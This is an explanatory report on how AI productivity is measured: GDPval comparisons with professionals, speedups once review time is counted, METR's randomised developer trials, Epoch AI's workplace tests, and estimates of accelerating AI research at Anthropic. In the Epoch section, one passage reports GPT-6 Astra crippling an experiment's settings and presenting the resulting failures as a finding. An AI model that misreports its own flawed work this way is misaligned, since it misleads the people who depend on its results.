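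## Office work: model time, review time and the employer's standard

METR's time horizons don't include the time people spend checking an AI system's work, but employers have to count it because somebody must read a budget or a legal memo before it goes to a client. Checking can take much longer than the AI took to do the work, and if the result isn't good enough, somebody has to redo it.

### Blind comparisons with professionals

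Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations for OpenAI's *GDPval*. They started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From the occupations in those sectors that are done mostly on a computer, they picked the ones with the highest total pay.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own jobs. Each task has a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets or design drawings, and a professional's finished work, which is the human baseline. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled results. Each model attempted each task three times and three people judged each attempt, so a model's score is based on nearly 2,000 comparisons. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

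Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first results. Graders rated 47.6% of its outputs as good as or better than the professional's work. They could sometimes guess which result came from a model, because Grok's name occasionally appeared in its outputs and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

The files' appearance seems to have influenced the results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 46% of comparisons on PDFs but only 14% on plain text, where layout can't help. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, so layout may not explain the whole difference. But GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI gave it a long prompt that dealt mostly with checking how its files looked.

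Later models did much better. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9% against professionals for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The latest ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo ratings, which compare the models with each other, so they don't show how often any of them would beat a professional. If the scale works as it does in chess, Opus would win about 51% of comparisons with either rival. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested gradually replacing the human baseline with strong models, which allows the ranking to continue after models overtake people.

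### Counting review and repeated work

A win rate says nothing about time, and the raw speedup (human time ÷ model time) ignores checking and failures. A more realistic calculation assumes that a person reviews the model's output and does the task from scratch if the output isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (share of outputs redone × human time).

In an invented example, a person does a task in 60 minutes and a model does it in 6, a tenfold speedup. A reviewer needs 10 minutes to check each output and has to redo 40% of them, at 60 minutes each. The expected time per task is then 6 + 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 40 minutes, so the speedup is only 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5.

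| Change to the example | Expected time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 minutes | 1.5 |
| The model takes 1 minute instead of 6 | 35 minutes | 1.7 |
| The reviewer redoes 20% of outputs instead of 40% | 28 minutes | 2.1 |
| Review takes 30 minutes instead of 10 | 60 minutes | 1.0 |

A model that takes one minute has a raw speedup of 60, but it saves only five minutes more than the original model. Halving the original model's failures saves 12 minutes. An employer who cares more about labour than deadlines could leave out the six minutes in which the model works alone. The person is then busy for 34 minutes on average, so the speedup in the original example is about 1.8.

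### GPT-5: 90 times as fast, or 1.12

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated both kinds of speedup. The professionals reported how long each task took them, and other professionals checked these times, which averaged 404 minutes. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce an output, and graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess one.

| Model | Win rate | Raw speedup | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
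|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Counting review and redone work reverses the order of the models. GPT-4o was the fastest by far, but a professional who used it would have lost time. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster, which is true only if review and redone work are left out. Including them also shrinks GPT-5's cost advantage from 474-fold to 1.18-fold when the professional tries the model once.

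With these times, trying the model once saves time only if it wins more than 28% of comparisons. At GPT-5.2's 70.9%, the work would be about 1.7 times as fast. Even a model that always won would make it only 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each output. Better models can therefore save much more time only if people also check the output faster, or trust it enough to check less.

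The last column of the table assumes that the professional keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough:

expected time = (model time + review time) ÷ win rate.

For GPT-5, this gives 113.5 ÷ 0.39 = 291 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues think the formula overestimates the time, because a user would improve the request after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. It could just as well underestimate the time, since it assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. If models fail some office tasks every time, as Nguyen and Fithian found for software, a professional could keep reviewing attempts at a task the model can't do.

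The one-try figure probably overstates the time saved in another way. It multiplies the average failure rate by the average human time, but models did best on tasks under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. Suppose a model succeeds at a one-hour task and fails at a nine-hour one. Multiplying the averages gives five hours of repeated work for the pair, but the professional has to do nine. The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's requests contained all the necessary context, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut them to less than half their length.

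However, the formula treats every output that doesn't beat the professional's as useless. OpenAI had other experts review the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the professional's. They rated about half as acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, 23% as better after all, and about 29% as unfit for use. If a professional had redone only the unfit ones, about 18% of all outputs, GPT-5's speedup would have been about 2.2.

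That 29% includes the 3% of losing outputs that experts called catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. The formula counts these only as lost time, because it assumes the reviewer always notices them.

### What an employer would accept

A paired comparison can't show whether work is good enough to use. Suppose a job has ten requirements. An output that meets nine of them will usually beat one that meets eight, though a manager would send both back. If two outputs meet all ten, one may lose because the other looks better, though the manager would have accepted either.

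*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave AI models work that its staff do regularly and scored the results with the rubrics it would use for an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

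Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable put too much information in a chart even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's style.

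Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the employee standard. Two of the six were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

This result is compatible with GDPval's high win rates, because Epoch's tasks require a model to find context that GDPval's requests supply, and one missed requirement is enough to fail. A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, since the items it misses may be the hardest ones. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

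The standard is also strict for people. Managers revise employees' drafts too, so a person's first attempt might often score below 100%. Epoch also dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable one in one try most of the time, and now partly automates that task. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, "none met the standard" will remain true of the rest even as AI does more of the work.

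### Real requests inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has also measured how often its agents succeed at tasks from its own researchers. For *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI classifier judged whether each request had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out requests with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that the classifier estimated would take a person four to eight hours.

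In the same report, OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows human direction, so a system can meet it without being able to finish such tasks alone.

A second *Research acceleration* report followed in November. The first two rows below show its estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other two rows are a rough calculation that applies METR's formula to those rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes for the two groups.

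| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks. This flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at very short task lengths. Two success rates are a weak basis for fitting a curve, especially for estimating success on tasks much shorter than two hours.

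Naam arrives at similar lengths. An extrapolation from benchmarks predicts an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

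### Why benchmarks predict much longer tasks

Part of the 133-fold gap comes from comparing different models. The 26.7-hour figure is a prediction for the best model anyone had, whereas the internal figures come from the models each company was using. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The benchmark figures in these ratios are still estimates converted from ECI scores.

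The gap is also smaller at 50%. Kinniment and colleagues measured a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is roughly 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October success rates.

Much of what remains probably reflects the tasks, since METR's are tidier than most real work. Naam argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks because evaluators need to score them automatically. Researchers' requests are more varied, and a single time horizon doesn't show how success rates differ between them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to check on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

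The human times also differ. METR's come mostly from people new to the task, while OpenAI's are a classifier's guesses. If those guesses are for a researcher who already knows the code, a task labeled as one hour might take METR's contractors several hours. The internal horizon would then be shorter even if the agent were equally good at both sets of tasks.

Help from people lowers the unassisted success rate too, because a researcher may correct an agent that would have found its own mistake ten minutes later. Nobody steps in like that during METR's tests. Some real requests may also be impossible. If a tenth of all requests were, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

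The internal figures have their own selection effect, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They may have learned which requests suit an agent, which would raise the success rate without the models improving. They may also have started to delegate harder work of the same length, which would hide an improvement. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better models and better delegation could both have contributed.

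Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are wrong and badly misleading about what AI can do now. That is a fair criticism of anyone who takes a week-long horizon to mean that a company can hand a week of ordinary research to AI. But the 33-fold ratio doesn't measure how far METR overstates AI's ability, because the two figures being compared are based on different definitions of an hour of human work. Timing METR's baseliners on a sample of OpenAI's real requests would show how much of the gap comes from how human time is measured and how much from differences between the tasks.

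## Software developers with and without AI

OpenAI's success rates for its own researchers depend on a classifier's estimate of how long each task would take a person. A randomised trial can replace such estimates with measurements by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI and which they do without it. This compares people's work with AI to the same people's work on similar tasks without it. The tasks have to differ because a programmer who has already fixed a bug knows the answer the second time.

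In early 2025, METR ran a trial comparing software developers working with and without AI, and it began a larger one that August. By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the baseline hard to measure.

### A coin toss for each task

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

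Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that task. On 136 tasks they could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. On the other 110 they could not use generative AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models.

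The developers reported their own working time, including any changes that a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens. The trial estimated

change in task time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This is a speedup of 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19). The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The 19% figure corrects for this.

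Measuring productivity by lines of code per hour would have reversed the conclusion. Developers wrote 47% more lines for each hour a task was expected to take when they could use AI. Since tasks took 19% longer with AI, that is about 24% more lines per hour worked (1.47 / 1.19). Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin toss, so that AI couldn't change what counted as a task.

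### What the developers believed

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Since they were always free not to use AI, they must often have chosen it when it slowed them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier. But if they had known they were working more slowly, they would not have reported a 20% time saving.

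Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to measure how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.

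Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown: the developers' overoptimism about AI, their deep knowledge of the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information about unwritten conventions. Inexperience with Cursor seems less important, because AI slowed down developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't. But 246 tasks are too few to test 21 explanations properly.

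The result applies to experts working on code they knew very well. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers building a very simple web server finished 56% faster with AI. Both results can be correct, because a developer who already knows a million lines of code has much less to gain from an assistant than one starting a new program.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. The 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Some of the projects were newer and smaller than those in the first trial.

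| | First trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
| Speedup | 0.84 | 1.22 | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. METR (2026) believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this largely on conversations with them and calls its own data very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its summary, that the new data suggest a material acceleration. The intervals alone don't support that claim, which depends on the argument that the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most.

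### Developers who won't work without AI

Developers who joined the trial had to do about half of their tasks without AI. More developers than before refused to join, and METR thinks they were the ones who expected the most from AI. If they were right about how much it helps them, their absence makes AI look less useful than it is.

Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

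Withholding a single task like that can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse, because developers were paid less for the hours they would lose by working without AI. But the cut could also have made AI look more useful, if the most expert developers left because they could earn more elsewhere and AI helps experts least.

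Some developers submitted tasks but didn't finish all the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to give up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI will be too short, which again understates AI's benefit.

Hours are also hard to count when a developer starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting. Counting the whole wait overstates the developer's labour and makes AI look slower. If only typing time is counted, AI looks faster because the time spent thinking about the agent's work is left out. METR considers these times unreliable, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

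Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between work done with and without AI. This could bias the result in either direction. Others had started choosing tasks that suit AI, which would make the measured time saving larger than the saving on the work they did before.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much time AI saves these developers. That is plausible, since refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks all leave savings out of the data. But nobody can calculate how much is left out, because the missing tasks have no recorded times.

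TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, analysed the tasks that METR did record. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer whom AI helped most, it was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the overall speedup to about 20%. TFD meant this estimate to be generous, but it isn't an upper limit, because the trial was missing tasks like the one that falls from 20 hours to 2, which saves far more time than any task in the calculation.

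Developers who have worked with AI for a year may also be slower without it than they used to be. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If so, the trial would measure what developers have forgotten as well as what AI adds, and better recruitment wouldn't solve that problem.

### Other ways to get a comparison

METR is considering shorter trials at higher pay, so that fewer developers refuse to take part. It is also considering having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop them from withholding particular tasks. But more developers might then refuse, and the results would be less precise because differences between developers would no longer cancel out.

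Another option is to give everyone the same tasks. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) asked 50 product designers and 50 product managers to attempt three design tasks with or without Figma Make, a tool that turns written requests into prototypes. Among those who completed the tasks, people with the tool took about 20% less time, and the product managers gained more than the designers. Leaving out people who didn't finish can distort the result if the tool affects who finishes. Stewart and colleagues work for Figma, which sells the tool.

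*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a much smaller test with a very different result. Over two days, a company's robotics developers did set tasks with and without an AI agent. On the first day, they finished 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit with the agent and 9 of 12 without it. On one 30-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it needed 14 and 26 minutes. The agent did produce better documentation on one task, but nobody finished that task in time. There were too few attempts to give a reliable average, but they show that agents could still slow professionals down in 2026.

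Giving developers set tasks keeps them from withholding work, but they then lack the long experience with a particular project that seems to have mattered a lot in METR's first trial.

Some researchers estimate times instead of using a control group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) measures the time with AI as ten minutes for each ten-minute period in which a person typed at least one message to the agent, and estimates the time without AI from the transcript. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long engineers who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have needed without AI. It treats the resulting gain as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

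### Why speed and value diverge

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives an example of this problem. A software engineer works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each type of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

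The old day's work would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a speedup of 1.5. To compare the value of the two days, METR assumes that

value = √(documents × pull requests),

so that extra pull requests are worth less and less unless the number of documents also rises. The value goes from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

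The three numbers move further apart as AI gets faster. In METR's more extreme example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one.

| Effect of AI on pull requests | Speedup on the old work | Gain in value | Speedup on the new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Five times as fast | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |

The gain in value lies between the speedup on the old work and the speedup on the new work, because timing only the old work ignores the benefit of doing more of what AI speeds up, while timing only the new work counts as saved some hours that nobody would have spent. METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, an academic might spend a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speedup on that week's work is at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9,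 even if the website hardly matters.

METR applies the same reasoning to an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80% and that people use it for about 11% of work. But the 80% comes from the requests that people chose to give Claude. Someone may translate a paragraph five times as fast with Claude without getting the same gain on all the translation they did before.

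The ordering in the table assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. The developers in the 2025 trial didn't know how much AI helped them, so the ordering could fail in practice. Someone who moves to tasks that only feel faster with AI could produce less value than before.

### Three times as fast, by their own account

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how AI changed the value of their work, for example by asking how many copies of themselves without AI an employer would need to replace them. The median answers to these questions were between 1.4 and 2.

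The speed question asked how much longer the respondents' current tasks would take without AI, so it measures the speedup on new work. METR's examples imply a gap between speed and value, and METR had expected a larger one than it found.

The answers may also be wrong. Respondents put their gain in value for March 2025 at a factor of 1.3, close to the speedup of 1.25 that the developers in the first trial believed they had achieved at about that time. Their measured speedup was 0.84, which means they were slower with AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so the trial can't refute its answers, but it is a strong reason not to accept them without other evidence.

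METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the trial may have made their answers more accurate, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

The sample is another weakness. METR found people through GitHub (a site where developers share code), university directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed replied, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer.

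Records of finished software also suggest that value grows much less than speed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to independent agents, produced on average:

- 17 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes)
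- 1.5 times as many projects
- 1.3 times as many releases of finished software

More new apps appeared in most of the four app stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the stores. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them.

This study also lacked a reliable no-AI group, because so many developers use AI privately that an apparent non-user may in fact use it. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Anything else that changed over that year could look like an effect of AI, so as a check they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

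Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, instead compared companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Across 718 companies, AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of completed tasks and projects didn't clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the code, wrote more comments and sent more of it back. As with office work, checking takes up part of the time AI saves. A developer who writes code faster can therefore truthfully report a large speedup even if the company finishes hardly any more work.

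### People and AI as a pair

All these comparisons measure whether people do better with AI than without it, but not whether the AI would do better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 74 papers. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most involved decisions, such as classifying images, and nearly all the AI systems predate today's chatbots.

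To combine results in different units, Vaccaro and colleagues used a standardised difference called Hedges' g:

g = (average of the pair − average of the reference) ÷ standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. A positive g means that the pair did better than the reference.

Across 370 comparisons, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = +0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74% of people working alone. But the pairs did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever scored higher (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Both calculations used the same results for the pairs and differed only in the baseline.

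The reversal is easier to see in individual experiments. The first two rows below come from Vaccaro and colleagues. The last row comes from the supplement to *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, which collected similar experiments published in 2021.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with people | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
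| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Choose a drug | 36% | 67% | 37% | +1 point | −30 points |

The maker of the hotel-review system could advertise a 14-point improvement in human accuracy, but a website owner who only wanted to remove fake reviews would do better to let the AI decide.

When people were better than the AI, the two working together usually beat either one alone, with an average g of +0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with an average g of −0.54. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to ignore bad advice, while people who are worse at it than the AI overrule good advice too often.

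The comparison is slightly unfair to the pair, because researchers pick the better of people alone and the AI alone only after seeing the scores. If people and the AI are equally good, one will still score higher by luck, and the pair has to beat that score. This can't explain a gap as large as the 30 points in the drug experiment.

A newer analysis found the same pattern for generative AI, which includes chatbots and coding agents. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The figure of −0.35 is lower than the one from 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it isn't clear that pairs have fallen further behind.

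Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. The other 91% could show that AI helps people, but not whether people with AI did better than the AI alone. The two averages therefore come from largely different experiments, unlike the averages in 2024. The agents may also have misread some papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Dividing up the work may help more than advice does. In AutoAnalysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, because experiments that divide up the work may differ in other ways too. The 2024 analysis found just three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few for a clear result.

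These results don't mean that a hospital should remove its doctors wherever an AI scores higher alone than with them. The experiments measured things like accuracy and quality, not who is responsible for a mistake. An employer also can't know whether an AI does better alone or with a person without testing both.

### Testing the pair

If people are going to use AI as a partner, evaluators could test the person and the AI together. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* divides the pair's result by the better of the results that the person and the AI get alone, so a score above 1 is a gain from working together. The average over 79 results was 0.96, and 38% of them were above 1. Researchers in the field had expected higher figures, with median guesses of 1.2 for the average and gains in half of the experiments.

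Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such tests "centaur evaluations" and want researchers to use them much more. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) agree in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They argue that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so tests of AI alone push developers towards systems that replace people and give them little reason to build systems that ask good questions or admit uncertainty. They cite an experiment in which making an AI more accurate made the human-AI pair less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

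One proposed study would use real problems from free software projects to compare four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working alongside an AI, and a person who hands work to an AI and checks it later. Evaluators would record how many problems each solved, how long it took, and whether people accepted the right suggestions. They would also test participants before and after, without AI, to see whether they had learned anything.

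The obvious objection to tests that involve people is that recruiting them takes weeks, while a new model can finish a benchmark overnight. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using quick tests of AI alone for early screening, simulated people during development, and real people shortly before release. They concede that simulated people probably get tired, make biased judgements and differ from one another less than real people do.

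People also vary in skill, including skill at using AI, which makes results noisy and hard to repeat. Kulveit and colleagues answer that medicine and psychology have long dealt with this by using larger samples and testing the same person in several conditions. METR's trials tested the same people in both conditions, but the more precise estimate in the follow-up still had an interval 24 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to 6 points would take about 16 times as many tasks, other things being equal. Joint tests can therefore detect large effects, but they are a poor way to rank two models that differ by a few per cent.

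Other critics say that good collaboration is a matter of taste. Kulveit and colleagues reply that evaluators can count things like corrected errors. That works for software, where a fix either passes its tests or doesn't, but less well for writing or design. Others say the subject belongs to human-computer interaction, an older field that studies how people use software. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the field's questionnaires and trained observers don't scale to a public ranking with hundreds of entries.

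The proposal also needs people who will work without AI, and METR's experience suggests that they are getting harder to find. Giving participants set problems would help, because they wouldn't lose time on their own projects. Evaluators who still couldn't recruit enough people could drop the group without AI and keep the other three conditions. They could no longer measure how much AI helps people, but could still test whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

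## AI companies measured against their own past pace

A randomised trial can show whether AI speeds up a bug fix, but not whether it speeds up a whole company. No leading AI company would do half its research without AI, and no comparable company works without it. Evaluators therefore assess whether AI is speeding up AI research by comparing a company's current pace of progress with its pace in an earlier period, when AI contributed little.

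Faster research produces better AI, which could speed up research again. In some economic models, this would compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic has a safety threshold at a doubling of its pace, so whether the company has crossed it can depend on which earlier period is used for comparison.

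### What a point on the index means

Measuring a pace over several years requires a scale that covers both weak old models and strong new ones. A single benchmark is unsuitable, because old models score near 0% on a hard one and new models score near 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by combining many benchmarks. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a method that exam boards also use, to place models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its usual form,

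expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))).

Each model has a single ability value, which is its index score. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, s. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results. The method can compare models A and C even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as each shares one with model B.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 140 on the index scores 50%, one at 150 scores 73%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 95%. Each ten-point rise on the index adds fewer percentage points than the one before, so evaluators need harder benchmarks to tell strong models apart.

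The size of a point on Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary. If Epoch AI doubled every number on the scale, 14 points a year would become 28 without any change in the models. The zero is arbitrary too, so a model at 168 isn't 20% more capable than one at 140. But the ratio of two rates is the same in any unit, so evaluators can ask whether the pace of progress has doubled.

On the invented benchmark, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 4, and a gain of 28 points multiplies them by about 16. Doubling the yearly gain on the index therefore squares the factor by which the odds improve each year.

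### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic between August and October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

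The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's figures:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025 ÷ pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
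| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR also considered other evidence and judges overall that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled. It calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a multiplier near 1.3 or 3.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could also argue that Anthropic had made one large jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

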